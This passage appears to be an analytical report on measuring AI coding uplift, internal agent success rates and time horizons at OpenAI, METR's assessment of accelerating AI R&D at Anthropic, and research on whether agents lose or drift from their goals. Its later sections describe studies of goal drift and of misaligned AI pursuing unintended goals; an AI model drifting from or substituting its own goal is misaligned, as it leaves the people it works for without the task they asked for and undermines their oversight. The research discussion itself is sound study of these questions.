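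METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still splits the day equally between the two, and so writes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 8 / 6 − 1, or 33%. The new day's work would once have taken 12 hours instead of eight, so uplift on new tasks is 12 / 8 − 1, or 50%. Uplift in value depends on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

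Under simplifying assumptions, including that people know how much AI helps with each task, uplift in value lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. The three can differ widely. If AI makes pull requests five times faster, and each used to take five hours, uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

METR's researchers use the term "Cadillac task" for a job that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth much less than the time it would once have taken. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken a programmer two days, and hardly anyone looks at it. The programmer can truthfully report an enormous speedup, but the firm is barely better off. Some of the tasks missing from METR's second trial may have been Cadillac tasks, while others were surely work that somebody needed.

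### One task for everybody

Giving every developer the same task prevents them from choosing what to work on. METR tried this in a pilot published in November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model some further training. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

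People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times. Every participant got a capable model, so nobody risked having to work by hand, a possibility that had driven people away from the earlier trial.

The pilot compares two models and has no group without AI, so we can't tell from it how much either model helped. If unaided people would have needed 16 hours to get the same result, Fable 5 would have made them about 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 had instead slowed people down by 19%, as the early-2025 tools did, unaided people would have needed only 6.7 hours, and Fable 5 would have made them about 1.5 times as fast.

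The task also suits AI unusually well, because a script's running time is easy to measure. The 2025 developers had to satisfy reviewers who cared about much more than speed, so the 1.8-fold difference between the two models may not hold for that kind of work.

### Counting what developers produce

Other researchers count what people produce in their ordinary jobs instead of timing tasks. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines three experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company, with 4,867 developers in total. The companies gave randomly selected developers an assistant that suggested code completions. These developers completed 26% more tasks than those without it, with a standard error of 10.3 points, or a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

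These companies randomized developers and let them choose their own work, so nobody had to submit tasks for random assignment. The weakness is that Cui and colleagues measured output mainly by the number of pull requests, which developers can raise by splitting one change into several.

Counting output can also miss damage that appears later. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, Hao He, Courtney Miller and colleagues (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor at first produced more commits (saved sets of changes) and lines of code, but that this gain had vanished by the third month. The projects' code also became more complex in the long term. Complex code is harder to change, so the extra output may make more work for whoever works on the project next.

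The gain lasted longer in a study of newer tools. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company was rolling out Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that programmers direct by typing instructions in a terminal. Engineers who adopted them merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

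How much the adopters would have merged without the agents is an estimate, because Microsoft didn't assign the tools at random. The researchers compared engineers who used either agent in the second week of January with colleagues who never used either. They used more than a year of earlier records to see how the two groups' output normally moved together. A statistical model then combined that pattern with the colleagues' output after the rollout to produce the estimate.

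As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened the previous October and, as expected, found almost no effect (−1.1%). This check can't rule out something else that affected only the adopters after January, such as a big product launch. The estimated gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be noise.

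The 24% gain is also relative to a workplace that already had AI tools. Microsoft's engineers had been able to use GitHub Copilot in their code editors for several years, for completions, chat and agent work. The study therefore estimates what command-line agents added, and gives little evidence of how those engineers would have done without AI.

The same engineers merged more pull requests in weeks when they used the agents more. Compared with weeks of no use, they merged 15% more in weeks with three days of use and 50% more in weeks with five or more. Much of this could be because engineers who have more coding to do in a given week have more reasons to open a coding agent. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat the result as an association. They are Microsoft employees, and they acknowledge that the company sells such tools and that merged pull requests don't measure whether the software got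 better.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to study how AI tools affect both the code developers write and the software they release. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But software releases rose only 20%, according to Quartz (2026). In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use.

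They attribute this to human bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release, and faster coding doesn't speed up those steps. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is close to fixed proportions.

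A standard formula for output gives a feel for that number. If A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the work that remains human, and the two matter equally (an assumption made here for simplicity), an elasticity of 0.25 implies

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If A and H both start at 1, raising A to 2.8, a gain of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Even an unlimited supply of A would raise it by only 26%. A very large gain in code is therefore compatible with a small gain in finished software.

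Studies often seem to contradict each other because they measure different things. *Who is using AI to code* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI use at the levels seen around the end of 2024 raised US developers' commits by only 3.6%, an average that includes many people who hardly used it. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviews the research and counts 187 measures related to productivity, of which each study typically used five. It concludes that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple claim that holds in every setting.

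### What uplift says about coherence

The fact that AI slowed expert developers down in early 2025 doesn't show that the agents of the time lacked coherence. These developers knew their code extremely well, so even a perfectly coherent agent could have slowed them down if it had no information about the project's unwritten rules and they had to read everything it wrote.

Lapses of coherence may have been part of the problem. An assistant that starts editing unrelated parts of a file has arguably lost track of its job, but it may also have misread the file or failed at the mechanics of making an edit. The trial measured how many minutes the person spent, and each of these failures can add the same number of minutes. The tasks also averaged only two hours, and developers could step in at any time, so the trial seldom tested whether the agents could stay on task for long.

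Developers are probably faster with AI now, given the Microsoft results and METR's own judgment, but this doesn't show that agents have become coherent. The assistants in Cui and colleagues' experiments only suggested completions for code that a person was already writing. They had no long-term goal, yet developers who had them completed 26% more tasks. A tool can therefore help developers substantially without any long-term coherence. The Microsoft engineers gained about as much from agents, but the two figures have different baselines, so they don't show that agents are no better than autocomplete.

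Public comparisons in early 2026 generally rated Claude Code above Copilot CLI for autonomous work. Yet Microsoft engineers who used only Claude Code merged 11% more pull requests in the weeks they used it, while those who used only Copilot CLI merged 25% more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that engineers used the tools for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI fitted better with how Microsoft operates. Either explanation would affect the increase in merged pull requests without affecting how long an agent can keep working toward a goal.

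Uplift can also hide how much of the coherence comes from the person. One senior Microsoft developer said that a coding assignment often took five to ten clarifying prompts, plus several more to report errors, with 10–15 minutes between them. The developer found this useful because the waits left time for meetings and for reviewing other people's work. The pair might stay on task for a whole afternoon even though the agent never worked for more than 15 minutes without correction.

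A more informative study would record how long agents work between corrections and what the corrections are about. A correction may fix a detail ("you've used the wrong date format") or return the agent to its goal ("that isn't what I asked for"). Session records contain this information. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists automated analysis of such records as one alternative to timed trials, though its aim is to measure how much AI speeds up research.

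A large speedup from AI tools could make an AI system pursuing its own goal look more capable of sustained action than it is, because that system would have no developer to correct it every 15 minutes. A slowdown could make it look less capable than it is, because the developers spent some of their time bringing code up to project standards that such a system could ignore.

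## Success rates in AI companies' own work

AI companies can measure how well their agents do ordinary work without running a trial, because their researchers give agents tasks all day and the sessions leave a record. Nobody has to work without AI or submit tasks for random assignment. The tasks also include the vagueness and missing context of real work. But because they weren't designed as a test, someone has to judge afterward how hard each task was and whether the agent finished it.

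### From session records to a horizon

The company takes a sample of the tasks its staff gave to agents and estimates how long each would have taken a person. It then judges from the record whether the agent succeeded and whether anyone had to step in. Finally, it groups the tasks by length, calculates a success rate for each group, and fits a curve to those rates to get a time horizon, much as on METR's chart.

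Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a program keeps crashing. The job would have taken a person about three hours, so it goes into the two-to-four-hour group. If the agent finds the fault alone, the job counts as an unassisted success. If the researcher has to tell it halfway through that the problem is the disk, not the network, the job doesn't count as an unassisted success, even if the agent then fixes the program.

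OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes the company's first attempt to measure success rates in its own work. An AI agent classified the sessions, looking for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Leaving out the uncertain cases probably tilts the sample toward clean tasks, since it is easier to tell whether a program runs than whether a plan was wise.

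Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once on more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

### OpenAI's figures for October

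OpenAI updated its method for a second report on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success in March | Unassisted success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and deliver their answers to users.

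OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The change could have raised the success rate if researchers learned which jobs agents do well, or lowered it if they came to trust agents with harder jobs.

The four percentages in the table are enough for a rough estimate of the internal horizons. Take three hours (more exactly 2.8, the geometric middle) as the typical length in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, and draw METR's usual curve through the two points. For October this gives β = 0.66 and a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. The 80% horizon is then

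2.2 hours / 4^(1/0.66) ≈ 16 minutes

For March, the same method gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark horizons, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points are very few to fit a curve to, and the 80% horizons are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. But the difference between the two trends matters because the best-known criticism of benchmark horizons that uses these data compares horizons at 80%.

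### Naam's ratios

Ramez Naam is a futurist and novelist known for early predictions about solar power and batteries. In September, he questioned recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). Two months later, he argued that data from OpenAI and Google contradict both METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it.

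His benchmark horizons don't come directly from METR's tests. He starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, and converts each score into the METR horizon that would normally go with it. For the frontier on 1 September, this gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, or 1,602 minutes. Naam calculates that this is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times his estimate for Google's, which uses the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Dividing gives the internal horizons:

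- OpenAI: 1,602 / 133 ≈ 12 minutes
- Google: 1,602 / 177 ≈ 9 minutes

At OpenAI, researchers could count on an agent to finish a job unaided four times out of five only if the job would take a person about 12 minutes or less. That is close to the 16 minutes from the rough curve above.

Naam also gives much smaller ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, which he calls model-matched. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the benchmark horizons must be shorter:

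| Comparison at 80% success | Benchmark horizon | Internal horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier on 1 September, OpenAI | 26.7 hours | 12 minutes | 133 |
| Frontier on 1 September, Google | 26.7 hours | 9 minutes | 177 |
| Matched models, OpenAI | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | 33 |
| Matched models, Google | 6.2 hours | 9 minutes | 41 |

The ratio of 133 compares agents at work inside OpenAI with the strongest frontier model in the index, whichever company made it. The ratio of 33 matches them with a comparable model. A factor of four in the 133-fold gap therefore comes from comparing different models, which is about seven months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Only the remaining factor of 33 is evidence of how benchmarks differ from real work.

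There is another reason to doubt the 26.7 hours. METR's 80% horizons have usually been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. At that ratio, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would go with a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, but METR's November update put the best models at about a work week. A 40-hour horizon at 50% would go with seven to ten hours at 80%, which is close to Naam's matched figures. (The ratio between the two horizons may have narrowed in recent models, so this isn't conclusive.)

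Naam also compares the internal data with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and finds that the scenario's horizons are more than 100 times too long. He adds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the scenario or extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He doesn't blame the forecasters, who had no data from real work.

### How much of the gap is real

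In an addendum, Naam addresses three criticisms: ECI may not be the ideal measure, Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and some of the tasks may be impossible. The criticism of ECI mainly affects the ratio of 133, since the matched horizons roughly agree with METR's own chart. Comparing matched models also answers most of the criticism about Anthropic, because a 33-fold gap between how OpenAI's agents perform on benchmarks and how they perform at OpenAI doesn't depend on how good Claude is. Anthropic's agents might still have a smaller gap, but Naam complains that the company hasn't released data detailed enough for outsiders to tell.

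Impossible tasks are a more serious problem at 80% than they look. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as an analysis of data that the company never recorded. If q is the share of impossible tasks and p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a possible task of length t, then

measured success = (1 − q) × p(t)

With q at 15%, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall, which are odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. On a curve about as steep as GPT-5's (β = 0.8), the effect is large:

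| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon becomes | 50% horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 times shorter | 1.3 times shorter |
| 15% | 5.7 times shorter | 1.6 times shorter |
| 20% | zero | 1.9 times shorter |

If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect agent has no 80% horizon. A classifier that marks good work as a failure has the same effect. METR gives a similar reason for not publishing horizons at 99%, where a few broken tasks could change the result a lot. Benchmark designers can find and repair broken tasks, but nobody repairs the requests in a company's logs. OpenAI excludes tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may remove many impossible tasks because people often drop them without a clear result, but it is unknown how many remain.

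The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors in the success rates. If the true October figure for tasks of four to eight hours were 31% or 39% instead of 35%, the 50% horizon on the rough curve would barely change, to 2.4 or 1.9 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 32 minutes or 4 minutes. More data on short tasks would reduce the problem, and Naam's estimate may well use such data, but the 50% comparison is safer. METR's work week is about 18 times the internal 50% horizon of 2.2 hours, which is still a large gap, though about half the one at 80%.

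METR's and OpenAI's figures may also count different people's hours. METR counts a newcomer's hours, which on some jobs were at least five times a maintainer's, but it isn't clear whose hours OpenAI's estimates refer to. If the classifier estimates the hours of an OpenAI researcher who knows the project, this difference alone could explain a factor of five or more. If 15% of tasks were also impossible, the two together would account for a factor of about 28 out of Naam's 33, even if agents were just as good at real tasks as at benchmark tasks. Nobody has measured either quantity at OpenAI, so the gap may still be real, but the calculation shows that a ratio of 33 between 80% horizons can arise without a large difference in skill.

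Errors in the estimated human times add to the problem. Even METR's staff can misjudge a task's length several-fold, and a model estimating it from a log may do no better. When some eight-hour tasks are counted as two-hour tasks and some short tasks as long ones, measured success falls less with length than true success does. The flatter curve makes the 80% horizon much shorter but changes the 50% horizon less.

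Counting every intervention as a failure lowers the horizon too. If agents succeeded without intervention on 20% of the longer tasks, and people intervened in more than half of all successes, agents and users together succeeded on more than 40%. Some interventions rescue an agent that has gone wrong. Others save a few minutes on a job the agent would have finished anyway, or add a request that the researcher forgot. Agents on benchmarks work without a supervisor's help or interruptions, so the strict count is the right one for measuring what agents can do alone, provided the interventions were necessary.

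Changes in what people delegate can hide progress altogether. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied users of OpenAI's Codex. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task of more than eight estimated human hours rose nearly tenfold. Grouping tasks by length corrects for some of this, but tasks of the same length can also become messier. Here is an example with invented numbers:

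| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on clean three-hour tasks | 60% | 80% |
| Success on messy three-hour tasks | 20% | 40% |
| Share of messy tasks | 25% | 75% |
| Overall success | 50% | 50% |

The agent has improved by 20 points on both kinds of work, but the company's figures show no progress. This objection and the weakness of 80% horizons both apply to Naam's evidence for slow growth. But OpenAI's success rates rose, so either the agents improved faster than the work got harder or the researchers chose more suitable tasks.

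Some of the difference in success rates probably remains after all these corrections. Training-run monitoring and serving code are both OpenAI's internal work, with the same classifier and the same rule about interventions, yet the success rate was 79% for monitoring and 25% for serving code. Task length may explain part of that gap, but a single time horizon hides a lot of variation in what agents can do. A benchmark with many tasks like monitoring would make the same agents look much better than one full of tasks like serving code.

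### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks before OpenAI's November report, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's report, but the finding concerns the models' capabilities on well-specified tasks.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

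The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were near 1.3 or near 3.

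METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI help. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup when it began in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

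Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points to an awkward difference between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report from August. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

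The published data could support a milder reading, in which some or all of the speedup was a one-off jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that it fits quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, which is still a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support a one-off jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models on METR's graph rule that out. METR's assessment also rejects a jump as the whole explanation.

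### Short unassisted horizons and fast progress

METR's finding at Anthropic and the low success rates at OpenAI measure different things. AECI is an index of benchmark scores, so if it grows twice as fast, progress on well-specified tasks is twice as fast. Agents could still remain poor at vague work, which is harder to train them for.

An agent also doesn't need to finish a job alone to save a researcher time. Suppose that a job would take three hours by hand and that writing instructions and checking the result takes 15 minutes. The agent succeeds alone 46% of the time. Otherwise the researcher spends another 30 minutes putting it right. The average human time per job is

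15 + 0.54 × 30 ≈ 31 minutes

which is nearly six times less than three hours. The 15 and 30 minutes are invented, but they show that an agent that fails at most three-hour jobs by OpenAI's strict standard can still save most of the time they take. The assumption that matters is that a correction costs much less than doing the job again by hand, which was often false for the developers in METR's first trial.

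Researchers can also run several agents at once. By October, agents at OpenAI were running for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at their average daily peak. Running time doesn't measure output, since an agent can spend all day on a bad idea. But the median respondent in a survey of 101 people said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months, which suggests the agents are useful to people who know how often they fail.

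Anthropic instead measures how much work Claude leads, meaning tasks that Claude mostly completes from a broad prompt under human supervision. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude can reasonably be said to have led this work, but it might not qualify as unassisted under a strict count of interventions.

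It is harder to explain how the researchers' own speedup could be large enough. Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of research, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve fast enough to make up for the computing power, which grows no faster than before. If methods used to supply a share s of all progress, then making overall progress a times as fast requires methods to improve

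1 + (a − 1) / s

times as fast. With a = 2 and s between one half and two-thirds, this comes to 2.5 to 3, the range Cotra suggests. She uses 2 to 3, since the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of each, so making discovery 2 to 3 times faster through labour alone requires labour to speed up 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, though METR's 2025 trial with developers showed that such reports can be far off.

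A tenfold speedup is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's figures, even if corrections take little effort. If agents made 80% of a researcher's work six times faster and left the rest alone, the researcher would be only three times as fast overall. On LessWrong, Kwa has discussed the kind of human bottleneck that Demirer and colleagues found. A commenter points out that if each unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work, someone who used to spend half their time on that other work could at most double their code output. Another commenter reports testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

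The conflict shrinks if the acceleration is smaller than METR's central estimate. METR gets a figure of 1.4 from all developers' models. With that figure, Cotra's method requires labour to be only about 2.6 to 3.2 times as fast, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Labour could be three times as fast even if agents fail at half of all three-hour jobs when left alone. Anthropic's agents may also be better than OpenAI's, or Anthropic's researchers may have found better ways to use them, and the redacted evidence might show which. From the public evidence, a moderate acceleration is easily consistent with short unassisted horizons, but a full doubling requires agents to help with nearly everything researchers do.

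Whether that is happening depends largely on judgment and ideas. In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The researchers OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". OpenAI had sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

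## Whether failure at messy work shows a lack of coherence

Failure at messy work isn't always a failure of coherence, because an agent with poor judgment may still know exactly what it is trying to do. An agent can fail a long task because it lacks a skill or context, judges badly, or loses or changes its goal. Only losing or changing the goal is a failure of coherence in the sense used here.

Suppose a museum gives an agent three days to move its catalogue from old spreadsheets into a new database.

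| Cause of failure | What the agent does | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Can't write a program that reads the oldest file format | A more capable model |
| Missing context | Lists objects as lost because nobody told it that a red cell means "on loan" | One fact |
| Bad judgment | Merges artists with similar names without checking a sample | A second opinion |
| Lost or changed goal | Starts tidying the museum's website and never finishes the catalogue | A reminder of the task |

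The last column suggests a way to tell the causes apart. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), a LessWrong post, proposes repeating the relevant information to the agent just before the point where it went wrong. If the agent then acts correctly, it had lost track of something it had been told. If it acts correctly once it has an easy way to ask for more information, it lacked context. The post attributes any remaining failures to the model's values, though failures caused by missing skill or bad judgment would also remain after both changes.

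Some failures are still hard to classify. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI models take over a simulated investment fund from an older, weaker model. The fund's goal had changed from low emissions to high profits, but the older model had left it holding low-emission stocks. Most of the new models recognised that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission ones. The researchers count this as drifting from the goal, because the instructions explicitly covered the whole budget. It could equally be bad judgment about what the goal required. The models already knew the goal, so a reminder would probably not have helped, and this favours the bad judgment explanation.

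### Measuring how scattered the errors are

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in an essay that fears of misaligned AI rest on the untested assumption that smarter machines will pursue their goals more consistently. Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite "hot mess" theory, that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent. The evidence came from a small survey in which five scientists ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the raters disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein called the results suggestive rather than definitive.

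Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with a measurement. The team, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave a model the same question at least 30 times and checked whether its errors were always the same. Statisticians split this kind of error into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average:

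error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

For a set of questions, the researchers divide the total variance by the total error. A score of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and a score near 1 means its failures are almost entirely scattered.

For programming tasks, they record whether each run passes each software test. If a share p of the runs pass a test, the error on that test is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose a job has four tests, and two agents each attempt it four times, failing exactly one test per attempt. The steady agent always fails the last test, while the scattered agent fails a different one each time.

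| | Steady agent | Scattered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs passing each test | 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% |
| Error | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Squared bias | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Error-incoherence | 0% | 75% |

Neither agent ever delivers a program that passes every test. With pass-or-fail scores, error-incoherence is the chance that a failed test would pass if the agent tried again. That chance is zero for the steady agent and three in four for the scattered one.

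### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tests included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about attitudes relevant to AI safety. In every setting, errors were more scattered when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

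Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more scattered.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy general-knowledge questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

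Averaging several answers to the same question makes errors less scattered. With o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. Averaging is little help to an agent whose actions can't be undone, because an action it has already taken, such as sending an email, can't be averaged with the alternatives.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

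### Objections to the measure

Critics objected most to calling this incoherence. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a model that makes few errors scores as highly incoherent if those errors are scattered, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. In the software-test version, error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate, so an agent whose pass rate improves from 10% to 90% also goes from 10% to 90% incoherent.

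One of the researchers replied that the word had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein also apologised for sloppy writing in the blog post but defended the measure. On this view, if a model's errors are nearly all variance, any unintended goal it pursues will differ between runs and over time, which makes it less dangerous.

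The defence works for separate runs but is weaker for what happens over time within one run. Suppose ten copies of an agent set out for Paris, and each travels straight to a different wrong city. Their errors are widely scattered, so their error-incoherence is high, but every copy stayed coherent in this report's sense because it pursued one destination throughout. If all ten instead forget where they are going at the same junction and stop there, their errors are identical and their error-incoherence is zero, even though every copy lost its goal and coherence failed completely.

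The finding about length could be evidence of drift within a run, but *Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers to a question than a short one. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the questions, whatever the model. Comparing runs on the same question doesn't rule this out. In programming, a run may also be long because the agent got stuck, so the length could be a symptom of the failure.

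The critics and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about the effect of model size. According to the first critique, in most of the experiments errors became more consistent as models got larger, or their consistency didn't change. The Gemma 3 models' errors, for example, became more consistent on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answers that incoherence clearly rises with intelligence in two of the three kinds of experiment. But those two, the survey of opinions and the tiny trained networks, are the least like AI agents at work. In their revised blog post, the researchers call the relationship inconsistent, which seems right.

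### Whether GPT-5 failed at random

On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. These results give a better idea of how much random drift there is in agents' work.

Suppose GPT-5 had all the skills it needed but had an even chance of failing any task of this length through random drift. METR runs each task six times, so the chance of six identical results on a task would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%. Nearly every task would have mixed results, but only a third do.

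If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the mixed third, two-thirds of its failures came on tasks it never completed. Missing skill explains those failures more easily than random drift does. The other third came on tasks it could sometimes do, so random drift may have caused some of them, but so may careless slips or guesses that only sometimes worked. Error-incoherence would be about 17%, meaning a second try would turn roughly one failure in six into a success.

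These figures put only a rough limit on random drift, because six runs are too few to show precisely how reliable an agent is on each task. An agent with a 90% chance of success passes all six runs only 53% of the time. The pattern is also consistent with drift that isn't random, because a task that distracts the agent on every run looks just like one it lacks the skill to do. The tasks were also clean, with the goal stated at the start, so messy work could produce more drift of either kind.

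### Reading the failed runs

Researchers can also look for the cause of each failure in the record of the run. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* for tasks involving websites, computer operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. They lengthened short tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. For websites and operating systems, they started only with short tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved every time.

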